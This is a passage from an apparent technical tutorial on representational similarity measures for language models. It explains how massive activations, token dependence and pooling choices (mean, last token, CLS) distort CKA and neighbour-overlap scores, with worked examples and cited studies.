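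Centring doesn't stop CKA from being inflated when one row is much longer than the rest. For two unrelated models with 1,024 rows and an effective dimension of 40, chance gives a CKA of 0.04. If row 1 is ten times as long as the others in both models, CKA rises to about 0.30, and if it is thirty times as long, to about 0.97. CKA rises because both models place the same item far from all the others, whichever direction each long row points in.

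Language models often produce such rows. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in the hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They called an entry a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest magnitude was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations appeared in only two of the model's 4,096 columns, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They emerged in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

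Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but they act as constants that the model's accuracy depends on. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average values, Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks barely changed. Setting them to zero reduced it from 69% to 37%.

Newer models also have massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports them in all 12 open models it tested, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced their appearance to one number in the input to a particular layer component, always at the same position in a given model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the state of the massive-activation token in Qwen3-4B points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, even though the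 model doesn't add a start marker to its input.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved what one long row does to the table of states for a single text. If M is the squared length of the first token's state and R is the total squared length of the others, the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other states line up with the first. When M is much larger than R, nearly everything in the matrix lies along one direction. They found that the first state's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in several models, usually within the first few layers, and that the lengths evened out again near the end. Comparisons of middle layers are therefore the most exposed.

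A long row can also hide similarity. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared a small Pythia model with a version that uses gated attention, which can reduce how much attention contributes to each state. The largest entry was 17,536 in the ordinary model and 378 in the gated one. If only one of two models has an extremely long first row, CKA can fall close to 0 even when all other rows match.

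A related problem is outlier dimensions, which are columns with large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs at only a few. Centring removes the constant part of such a column, but if its values also vary a lot, it can still determine most of the CKA score. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to these columns, as *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) discusses.

*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the resulting scores can be. It compares Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B, which share a tokenizer, so unmatched rows cannot explain the result. CKA between the middle layers averaged 0.98 and varied little between pairs of layers, although the models scored 24% and 83% on a mathematics test. A few massive dimensions dominated the scores. Removing them changed which layers matched best and brought the pattern closer to one where layers match those at a similar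 depth. It also lowered a related score, the cosine between one model's states and a projection of the other's, from 0.88 to 0.29.

Similar effects occur in image classifiers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found large blocks of layers with very high CKA between them. Removing the direction of largest variance nearly eliminated these blocks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) found that a few images dominated that direction.

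The simplest remedy for token-level comparisons is to leave out special tokens and the first token of each text, then check the norms of the remaining rows. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* excluded the same positions before averaging. In some models, full stops, commas or words such as "and" also have massive activations, so dropping the first token isn't always enough.

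### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA leaves out each item's similarity to itself, which causes most of the inflation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the n × n tables of dot products between items.
2. Set the diagonal of each table to zero.
3. From every off-diagonal entry, subtract the sum of its row divided by n − 2 and the sum of its column divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero.
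4. Multiply the matching entries of the two adjusted tables and add up the products. Divide the total by the square root of the same total for K with itself times that for L with itself.

In the four-text example, step 3 gives model A −4/3 for the pairs 1–4 and 2–3, and 2/3 for the other four pairs. Model B has 4 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, and −2 for the others. The products of A's and B's values add up to 8 over the six pairs, and the squares add up to 16/3 for A and 48 for B. Debiased CKA is therefore 8/√(16/3 × 48) = 8/16 = 0.50, compared with 0.83 before the correction.

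Of the 24 possible pairings, 16 give 0.50 and 8 give −1.00, so the average is exactly 0. RSA with Spearman correlation also averages 0, because over all pairings each distance in one list is matched with every distance in the other equally often. Debiased CKA needs at least four rows. It can be negative, and a small negative score means there is no sign of similarity.

Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing a random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as the second matrix became wider; the formula above predicts a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71. Debiased CKA stayed near 0 throughout. In the brain data, debiased CKA was near 0 when the images were shuffled and slightly positive for some brain areas when they were in the right order.

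The correction assumes that all the columns are present. Chun and colleagues show that if a researcher observes only Q columns of each representation, debiased CKA comes out too low by a factor of about

1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) ).

A further correction is meant for neuroscience, where electrodes record only a few of the brain's neurons. A language model's states are fully available, so the correction is needed only if someone keeps a random subset of columns to save memory. Without the correction, two identical representations would score about 0.50 with 100 columns from each model and an effective dimension of 100.

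Debiasing also can't correct for rows with large norms that occur in every text. Suppose a comparison uses 10,000 token rows from 100 texts, with an effective dimension of 40. If each text's first row has ten times the norm of the other rows and points in the same direction in every text, debiased CKA between two otherwise unrelated models is above 0.95. The correction removes each first row's similarity to itself but keeps its similarity to the other 99 first rows.

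### Shuffling the rows

A permutation test finds the chance level for any measure by breaking the pairing on purpose. Gröger and colleagues use the following procedure for data with one row per text:

1. Compute the score with the rows correctly paired.
2. Put the second model's rows in a random order and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the second step K times, for example 200. These scores form the permutation null.
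4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value. With 200 shuffles, it cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.
5. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, and find the value τ that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st score from the bottom.
6. Report the calibrated score, (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the real score is below τ.

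A raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 when τ = 0.80 and 0.83 when τ = 0.10. The test only reorders states that have already been computed, so it doesn't require running the models again. For CKA, Gröger and colleagues found that calibration closely matches the debiasing correction. The main advantage of calibration is that it also works for measures without a known correction.

The p-value measures how often chance alone would give a score at least as high as the observed one, while the calibrated score measures how far the observed score is above chance. With 100,000 texts, a CKA of 0.01 could be far above every shuffled score and still indicate very little similarity.

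Many studies compute a score for every pair of layers and report only the highest. This raises the chance level again, because the best of many random scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues gave two artificial models independent random states at every layer, with eight times as many columns as rows. The highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation.

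The test must therefore also repeat the selection. Each shuffle applies the same new order to all the second model's layers, recomputes the whole table of layer scores and records the table's maximum. The test then compares the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

### What calibration did to a claim of convergence

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that more capable language models come to resemble vision models. They compared three families of language models with five families of vision models, 204 model pairs in all, on the original study's 1,024 images and captions. As in that study, they averaged the language models' states over tokens and used the highest-scoring pair of layers.

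Model width ranged from about 0.19 to 8 times the number of rows. For two isotropic representations of equal width, chance CKA would be 0.16 at the lower end and 0.89 at the upper end. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so raw scores could rise with model size even if the representations were no more similar.

For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity scores and the language models' capability:

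| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the trend in CKA therefore seems to come from width and from choosing the best layers. Although the correlation was 0.45, the calibrated scores showed no systematic rise with model size. Neighbour overlap kept its trend, because its chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, and doesn't depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

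### Neighbour overlap in larger collections

Neighbour overlap depends on the number of rows for a different reason. If k stays at 10 as texts are added, the measure tests finer distinctions. In a set of 1,024 captions, the nearest neighbour of a caption about a red sports car may be any other caption about a vehicle, while in a set of millions it may be one about the same model of car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026) measured this effect for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. They kept the same 1,024 image-caption pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

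| Pairs searched | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 | Chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 | below 0.000001 |

Compared with chance, the agreement is stronger in the larger collection. But identical representations would score 1 at any size, so the low score means that an item's close neighbours are almost entirely different in the two models. When k was set to 1% of the items, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew.

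The trend with capability also depends on this choice. With a million pairs and k = 10, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better, but the trend returned when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues point out that 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. They therefore argue that the local agreement that remained after calibration is agreement about broad categories. This seems right, and it fits the calibration result, which shows that the agreement exceeds chance but not how fine-grained it is.

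Larger collections don't lower every score this much. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models or OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. But the two OpenLLaMA models belong to one family, so this doesn't show how much overlap language models from different developers would keep. The largest collection also came from a different source than the smaller ones, which may account for some of the drop.

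Overlaps are comparable only when n and k are the same. A study should report overlaps at several values of k, including one that is a fixed share of n. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this dependence by using Information Imbalance, which measures how highly one model's nearest neighbours rank among all the distances in the other. The score is 0 for perfectly similar representations and 1 for unrelated ones.

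### Tokens from one text are not independent

Ten thousand token rows from 50 texts contain much less independent information than 10,000 separate texts. Tokens from the same text share a subject, a style and much of their context, so their states tend to resemble one another in any model.

In an extreme case, two models each give all 200 tokens of a text the same state, and these states have an effective dimension of 40 across texts. If the models arrange the 50 texts in unrelated ways, their CKA is about 0.44, the chance level for 50 rows. Shuffling the 10,000 token rows individually gives about 0.002, so 0.44 looks overwhelmingly significant, but the test has only detected that tokens from the same text stay together in both models.

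Debiasing hardly changes the 0.44 because it removes only 10,000 diagonal entries from the table of similarities, which has 2 million entries for pairs of rows from the same text.

Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples require restricted permutations that preserve the groups. For token-level comparisons, this means shuffling whole texts:

1. Take the same number of matched rows from every text, for example the first 20 shared boundaries after the opening token, and leave out texts that have fewer.
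2. Keep each text's rows together and in order.
3. Shuffle the texts in the second model, so that row 1 of one text meets row 1 of another, row 2 meets row 2, and so on.
4. Recompute the score and continue as in the ordinary test.

In the extreme case, the shuffled scores are then about 0.44, and the real score no longer stands out from them. The same rule applies to larger groups, so chapters of one book or near-copies of one web page should move together.

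Another option is to pick one random row from each text, compute debiased CKA, and average the result over many picks. This removes the dependence between rows from the same text, but each score is based on only as many rows as there are texts.

### Stricter nulls

A score above the permutation null shows that two models' states are related in some way. The relation may be trivial, because any two models that read the same texts receive the same words in the same order. A stricter test restricts the shuffle so that the paired rows still have something in common:

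| What paired rows still share | How to shuffle | What a higher real score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Whole texts, freely | Some relation, perhaps only through length or topic |
| Length or topic | Whole texts, within one length band or topic | Agreement about differences within the band or topic |
| Position | Each row with rows at the same position in other texts | Agreement beyond the effect of position |
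| Word identity | Each row with rows in other texts where the same word ends | Agreement about the context of the word |

For example, two models might score 0.60, while shuffling the rows freely gives 0.05 and shuffling them only among occurrences of the same word gives 0.55. Most of the models' agreement would then come from the identity of the word, and only a little from its context. If the models use different tokenizers, the shuffle should match whole words, not tokens.

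Shuffling rows only within the same token position also exposes the problem with first tokens. After a free shuffle, the very large first-token states no longer line up, so the shuffled scores are low and the real score looks high by comparison. When first tokens are swapped only with other first tokens, the shuffled scores stay almost as high as the real one.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, use regression to remove the effect of similar inputs. Two nearly identical images produce similar states in almost any network, trained or not. Their method works as follows:

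1. Compute K⁰, the table of similarities between the inputs themselves, for example between the pixels of two images.
2. Compute the table K of similarities between the states in each model.
3. For each model, find the number α that makes K − αK⁰ as small as possible, measured by the sum of its squared entries.
4. Use K − αK⁰ in place of K. For CKA, first remove the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction may create, since CKA requires a table without them.

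They tested the correction on the first layer of several image classifiers. Before it was applied, two networks with heavy random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images. After the correction, the noisy pair scored 0.43 and the related pair scored 0.72, so the related pair ranked higher, as one would expect. This test used only 20 images, so the small number of rows probably raised the 0.99 score. In a larger test, the corrected CKA distinguished all 50 pairs of related networks from random ones in the fourth of eight blocks of layers, while ordinary CKA distinguished 0% to 28% of them. Neither version worked well in the later blocks.

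Text has no obvious equivalent of pixel similarity. One option is the share of words that two texts have in common, which doesn't depend on either tokenizer. Another is similarity between the models' input embeddings, which also captures some of the effect of a shared tokenizer. The corrected score depends on this choice, and the correction can remove real agreement too. For example, two texts about the same court case share many words, but a good model should also place them close together for reasons beyond the words. The corrected score therefore measures only the agreement that the input measure can't predict, and it is best reported next to the uncorrected one.

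## Turning a text into one vector

When each row represents a whole text, the two tokenizers' token boundaries only have to match at the end of the text. The researcher has to reduce each text's hidden states to a single vector, a step called pooling. Pooling leaves far fewer rows than a token-level comparison, so the chance level of ordinary CKA is higher.

Suppose that a text has T tokens and that h₁ to h_T are its states after one layer. The common methods are:

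| Method | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | h_T | Every earlier state |
| Mean | (h₁ + … + h_T) / T | Which state was at which position |
| Weighted mean | w₁h₁ + … + w_T h_T, with weights that add up to 1 | The same, and most of the content of states with small weights |
| Maximum | In each column, the largest of the T values | All the other values, and where the largest ones were |
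| First token or CLS | h₁ | Every later state |

First-token pooling comes from encoders such as BERT, which put a marker called CLS in front of the text. Attention in these models runs in both directions, so the state at CLS can contain information from the whole text. In a model with causal attention, the first state depends only on the first token. If the model adds a start marker, that state is the same for every text, so centring reduces all the rows to zero, which leaves CKA undefined.

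A less obvious problem with maximum pooling is that its result depends on the choice of axes. The maximum of the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the states are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their maximum has length 1. Rotating the pooled vectors does not change the CKA score, but rotating the states before maximum pooling can. With averaging, rotating before or after pooling gives the same vector.

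### Averaging states that have seen different amounts of text

In an encoder, every state in the average can depend on the whole text, but under causal attention only the last state can. In a text of ten tokens, the first token can then affect all ten states, while the tenth can affect only its own. The mean therefore gives more weight to the beginning of the text.

Weights that rise with position reduce this imbalance. With w_t = t/(1 + 2 + … + T), the last state in a ten-token text gets a weight of 18%, instead of 10% under equal weights. A model can also learn the weights. Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) found in *Pool Me Wisely* that weights trained for text classification were nearly equal, while those trained for next-token prediction concentrated on the last token. But learned weights are awkward for comparing two models because each model would have its own.

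The tokenizer also affects the mean. In "unbelievable results", tokenizer A from the earlier example produces three tokens for the first word and one for the second, so "unbelievable" gets 75% of the weight. Tokenizer B produces two and one, so the same word gets 67%. Rare words, numbers and non-Latin scripts can have different weights in the two models for the same text. Averaging only the states at shared boundaries solves this, because both averages then cover the same places in the text.

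A single massive activation can also dominate any plain average, and the result depends on how many tokens are averaged, as *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) argues.

### How pooling hides differences and similarities

Suppose a model's states have two coordinates. The first is 1 for the dog and −1 for the man, and the second is 1 for whoever bites and −1 for whoever gets bitten. The verb's state is (0, 0).

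| Sentence | State at "dog" | State at "man" | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Man bites dog | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The individual states show who bites whom, but the mean and the maximum are the same for both sentences. A second model might encode the words but not the roles, with (1, 0) for the dog and (−1, 0) for the man. Its means are also (0, 0), so the averages don't show that only the first model represents roles.

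The last-token vectors differ, but so do the second model's, simply because the sentences end in different words. It would be better to end both sentences with "today", because the two states at that word can differ only if the model has carried something forward from the earlier words.

Real states rarely cancel this neatly, but averaging may partly explain a result described earlier. Wu and Khosla averaged the states over each sentence and found that swapping roles in one model's sentences barely changed the RSA score.

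Averaging can also erase a similarity that a single token carries. For example, eight texts of ten tokens each could cover every combination of negated or not, past or present, and question or statement. In both models, the first coordinate of the token vectors is 5 or −5 at one token, depending on whether the text is negated, and 0 at the other nine. The second coordinate is 1 or −1 at every token, depending on tense in model A and on whether the text is a question in model B.

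| Vector for each text | Values | CKA between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| State at the word that carries the negation | (±5, ±1) | 0.998 |
| Maximum | (5 or 0, ±1) | 0.98 |
| Mean | (±0.5, ±1) | 0.06 |
| Last token, if it is another word | (0, ±1) | 0 |

The models' representations of negation match perfectly, but averaging divides that signal by ten while leaving the differences between the models at full strength. A real model can copy the negation from the word that carries it to later tokens, which would strengthen the signal in both the mean and the last token.

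How much a last-token vector reflects the rest of the text depends on the layer. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) compares last-token vectors with mean vectors at layer 3 of four models. The last-token vectors changed less when the text was paraphrased, but they also changed less when its meaning changed. This may be because the last token's vector contains little information about the rest of the text at such an early layer.

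### How the last state depends on the ending

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that a causal model learns to predict the next token, so its last state isn't trained to summarise the text. The last state depends on the final token and on what is likely to come next, so the ending a researcher chooses can matter as much as the text before it.

A full stop is a natural place for a text to end, and the model's state there may contain a lot of information about the preceding text. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Microscope* that punctuation and small words such as articles carry a surprising amount of context, and that removing them lowered accuracy on two benchmarks. But many parts of the state also respond to the full stop itself. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight learned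 features that mark the end of a sentence.

If every text ends in a full stop, centring removes whatever these features add equally to every row. But if half end in a full stop and half in a question mark, the features split the rows into the same two groups in both models. As with cooking and football, this split alone can bring CKA close to 1. Giving all the texts the same ending would remove that agreement without changing the models.

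Models may also use full stops differently. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests this by replacing the states at chosen positions with those from another prompt and checking whether the output changes to match. In GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, the first full stop began to affect the output at about the depth where the words of the first sentence lost their influence, as if the information had moved to the full stop. Gemma showed almost no such effect. Comparing GPT-2 with Gemma at the full stop could therefore mean comparing a state that represents the sentence with one that doesn't.

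When a text stops mid-sentence, the model's final state has to carry information about the next word, such as "bowl" or "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", or "guilty" or "not" after "The jury found the defendant". The final states of such texts therefore tend to be arranged by what comes next, and two models that predict well will agree on much of this arrangement. Their similarity score may be high even if they represent the texts' subjects differently.

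Where the text is cut also matters. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens can leave two models at different words. Cutting inside a word forces a token boundary where the full text might not have one, and *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) shows that this distorts the model's predictions. This second problem is common in languages that don't reliably separate words with spaces. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoided both problems when they fitted maps between three models. They used each sentence in full and its first half, cut at a word boundary, so that the last token fell on the same word in every model.

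**Fixed prompt endings.** Another option is to add the same words after every text. In *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) put each sentence in quotation marks, followed it with "means in one word:" and an opening quotation mark, and used the model's state at the end as the vector. For "A jockey riding a horse.", the word closest to that state was "equestrian". Without "in one word", the closest tended to be a word like "The", because the model was predicting the first word of a long explanation.

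Small changes to such a template can have large effects. Jiang and colleagues gave BERT a similar template, in which the model fills a blank, and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. The correlation was 73.44 (out of 100) with a full stop after the blank and 33.89 without it. BERT isn't a causal model, but such a large drop from removing one character is a good reason to test more than one template.

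A fixed ending removes the differences between final tokens, which lowers a score that depended on them. It can also raise a score by giving both models the same task. For example, at the end of the Winogrande prompts described earlier, each model was about to predict 1 or 2. Suppose the final states encode only this choice, the two options are equally common, and the models choose the same option on a fraction *a* of the prompts. CKA is then (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.81 when they agree on 95% of the prompts and 0.25 when they agree on 75%. The score measures agreement about answers, and the models could have represented the sentences in the same way until the last few layers.

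Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights. Some researchers instead train a causal model further to produce text embeddings. This may give better vectors, but it changes the model they set out to compare.

The effect of pooling on a similarity score can also differ between models. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used CKA to compare how six models arrange colour descriptions with how people perceive the colours. Mean and maximum pooling gave similar results. With last-token pooling, agreement collapsed for Gemma and Mistral, but its peak could rise for Llama and Qwen. Loyola and colleagues suspect that token position or prompt format is responsible. A ranking of these models would therefore depend on the pooling method.

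### A dispute about multilingual encoders

A disagreement that began in 2019 shows how pooling can affect a study's conclusion. The question was whether the representations of a sentence and its translation grow more similar in the deeper layers of multilingual BERT, a 12-layer encoder trained on Wikipedia articles in more than 100 languages.

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, concluded that they don't. They gave the model 15,000 sentence pairs from the XNLI test, along with their translations. They kept the CLS state, which has 768 numbers, and compared languages with PWCCA, a measure based on canonical correlation analysis. This analysis finds the two combinations of columns, one from each matrix, that correlate best with each other, then the next best two, and so on. PWCCA averages these correlations, giving more weight to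 the more important combinations.

Similarity between languages was highest near the input and fell steadily with depth, apart from a jump at the last layer. The pattern remained after further training on XNLI. Singh and colleagues also found that grouping languages by these scores gave a result much like linguists' family trees, and concluded that the model separates languages instead of bringing them into a common space.

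Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, found nearly the opposite. They removed the special tokens, averaged the remaining states in each sentence, and measured similarity with CKA. In models fine-tuned on specific tasks, similarity between English and Russian rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined. The original model and the other languages showed the same trend.

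Muller and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on a similarity score. They reset two layers at a time to random values, trained the model to parse English sentences, and tested it on other languages. Resetting the first two layers lowered the parsing score by 0.96 points on English and by an average of 15.77 points on the other languages. Resetting the last two had almost no effect on English and slightly improved the other languages. This supports the view that the lower layers align the languages. They noted the conflict with Singh and colleagues' findings but left it unresolved.

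Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, then tested both designs on the same data. They used 10,000 translated examples from extended XNLI for each of five language pairs, pairing English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French. They combined the two pooling methods with PWCCA, CKA and SVCCA. SVCCA, another correlation measure, first reduces each matrix to its main directions.

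| Pooling | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | Languages diverge with depth | Languages converge | Languages converge |
| Mean | Languages converge, but less clearly | Languages converge | Languages converge |

In *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, Del and Fishel (2022) found the divergence only when they used CLS and PWCCA together, so changing either the pooling or the measure was enough to remove it. People often cite the study for showing that pooling caused the conflict, but the paper attributes the conflict to pooling in one passage and to the measure in another.

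They base their argument against CLS pooling on two further tests. In the first five layers, the cosine between the CLS states of a sentence and its translation was close to 1, but so was the cosine between unrelated sentences. They then looked for each English sentence's closest match among 10,000 sentences in the other language. With CLS, the closest match was almost never the translation in layers 0 to 4. CLS did better in later layers, but mean pooling was still about 30 percentage points more accurate.

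This makes sense because BERT's training uses only the last layer's CLS state to predict whether one sentence follows another, which does little to make earlier layers gather a summary there. Before the first layer, the CLS vector is the same for every text in every language. The high similarity that Singh and colleagues found near the input may therefore reflect states that hardly differ between texts.

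The matching test and the layer resets both support convergence, so the dispute seems settled for this model. But mean pooling with CKA may be unreliable for other models. Del and Fishel (2022) trained three versions of another multilingual encoder that differed only in how they normalised their states. All three transferred equally well from English to other languages. In one, CKA between mean-pooled translations dropped to about 0 from layer 6 onwards, although more than half of the English sentences still had their French translation as the closest match. The correlation measures gave about 0.5 to 0.8 in the same layers. Del and Fishel didn't identify the cause. It could be a few dominant directions that differ between the languages, because CKA gives large directions much more weight.

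### States from text that the model writes

All the methods so far pool the states of a text that the researcher supplies. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, also pooled the states that a model produces while it writes. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 captions from WIT, the Wikipedia collection mentioned earlier, and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. They pooled the final-layer states of the first 128 tokens it wrote, then used debiased CKA to compare the resulting vectors with the vision model DINOv2's vectors for the images.

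The average over the generated tokens scored 0.410, while the average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184. Other ways of pooling the generated tokens did worse than the mean:

| Pooling of the generated tokens | Debiased CKA | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.154 |
| Maximum | 0.35 | 0.124 |
| Weighted by attention | 0.29 | 0.098 |
| Best single position | 0.29 | 0.091 |

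Wang and colleagues chose the single position that agreed best with DINOv2, which gave it an advantage, but it still scored well below the mean. They also averaged the first, middle and last thirds of each generated text separately. Mixtures of the three scored higher than any one alone, which suggests that different parts of the text contribute different information. The same happened when they mixed several texts written for one caption, and when they replaced the captions with mathematics problems, science questions or protein names.

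Averaging the prompt's tokens brought no such gain and did only about as well as the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to causal attention, which prevents early tokens from drawing on the rest of the caption, so including them in the average dilutes the later ones.

The prompt's score of 0.184 would probably have been higher at a middle layer. Wang and colleagues used the final layer for both scores, but they found that prompt states agree best with the images in the middle layers. The generated text's score of 0.410 reflects both how the model represents the caption and what it recalls about the subject, because the generated text adds facts. Given a caption about the closed Poolbeg generating station, for example, Qwen wrote that it is a power station in Dublin, which the caption doesn't mention.

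The last generated token was a poor choice. When Wang and colleagues compared each caption's ten nearest neighbours with those of its image, the overlap was 0.121 for the mean over generated tokens, 0.078 for the mean over the caption, 0.062 for the caption's last token and 0.029 for the last generated token. Stopping generation after 128 tokens usually cuts the text off mid-thought, so its last state has the same weakness as the last state of any text that ends mid-sentence.

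Averaging removes random variation, which might raise a score even if the average contained no extra information about the image. To test this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times and recomputed the score each time. The vectors without noise scored higher when images were paired with their correct captions, but not when the pairs were shuffled.

In the figure's caption, Wang and colleagues call averaging "a confounder for alignment between unrelated kernels" (a kernel is a table of similarities between items). This seems to contradict their conclusion in the text that averaging alone can't explain the improvement. The two statements are consistent if the caption names the suspected problem and the text gives the result of the test.

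The suspicion was reasonable, because their appendix shows that adding noise raised the ordinary CKA score even though the noise contained no information about the images. Noise spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the chance level of ordinary CKA but not that of debiased CKA. The test is still incomplete, because the noise was equally strong in every direction, unlike the differences between real tokens. The prompt result also helps here, since averaging the prompt's tokens removes variation too but didn't improve the score.

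**Running one model on another's text.** Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B and the smaller OLMo3-7B-Think each generate 128 tokens per caption, then ran both models on both sets of texts. As the average included more tokens, agreement between Qwen and DINOv2 kept rising on Qwen's own text but rose and then fell on OLMo's. The researchers suggest that later parts of OLMo's text conflicted with what Qwen had learned. For example, OLMo placed the Poolbeg station in Ontario.

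OLMo also benefited from averaging over its own text, but its states agreed with the images even better when it read Qwen's. Part of the effect therefore comes from the quality of the text, regardless of which model reads it. Another part seems to depend on which model wrote it. When Qwen read its own text, the score for individual tokens went through recognisable phases, including a rise as the model began to recall facts. These phases disappeared when either model read the other's text, but remained when the smaller Qwen3-8B read Qwen3-14B's text, so the reader can apparently be a close relative of the model that wrote the text.

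This complicates any comparison of two language models based on generated text. If each model processes its own text, row i of the two matrices comes from the same prompt but different words, and a low score may only mean that the models generated different things. If both process the same text, at least one of them is processing text it didn't generate. The clearest design reports three scores, one with both models processing the first model's text, one with both processing the second's, and one with each processing its own.

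### What accuracy tests can add

Several studies compare pooling methods by how well a simple classifier can detect a property of a text from its pooled vector. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a text with the property gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. These studies show which information a vector contains, but not which pooling method gives the right similarity between two models.

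*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is the largest comparison. It tests 19 pooling methods on 17 properties, such as academic tone and toxicity, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens.

| Method | Average AUROC | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (based on windows of tokens) | 0.780 | 0.008 |
| Mean | 0.770 | 0.008 |
| Last token | 0.764 | 0.026 |
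| Maximum | 0.748 | 0.013 |
| First token | 0.502 | 0.009 |

The top three methods have similar averages, partly because some properties are easy for every method and others are near chance for all. On properties of medium difficulty, the hierarchical method beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The last column may matter more for comparing models, because last-token pooling worked almost as well as any method in Llama but clearly less well in Mistral. It may therefore capture unequal shares of what the two models represent.

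Agarwal also used the pooled vectors to steer the models' writing towards each property. The effects were small, and the differences between pooling methods were barely distinguishable from noise. So a pooling method that detects a property well may not steer well.

The best method depends on the property being detected. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token was slightly better than the mean for detecting the truthfulness of an answer in all three of their models, and significantly better in two. For the sentiment of a review, the mean was slightly better, but not significantly. They suggest that sentiment is spread over the whole review. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging the last five or ten tokens was often as good as using the last token alone on one dataset and often worse on another.

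Ennadir and colleagues found much larger differences when they trained small classifiers on top of fixed models. With Llama3-8B, the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity was 0.624 for the mean and 0.017 for the last token. In next-token prediction, the correct token was among the top ten guesses 91% of the time with the last token and 56% with the mean. They also derived limits for a simplified one-layer model on how far a small change in the input can move the pooled vector. For a text of T tokens, the limit for the mean is 1/√T times the limit for the last token. This fits the idea that averages are steadier but less sensitive to detail, although the limits don't show how a trained model behaves.

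### Choosing a method

1. Start from the claim. For a claim about what the texts are about, average the states. For a claim about what the models are about to predict, use the last state. If the claim concerns one word, such as a negation, compare the states at the end of that word and don't pool at all.

2. Pool the same places in both models. Average over shared boundaries or word ends, and leave out special tokens and any position with a massive activation.

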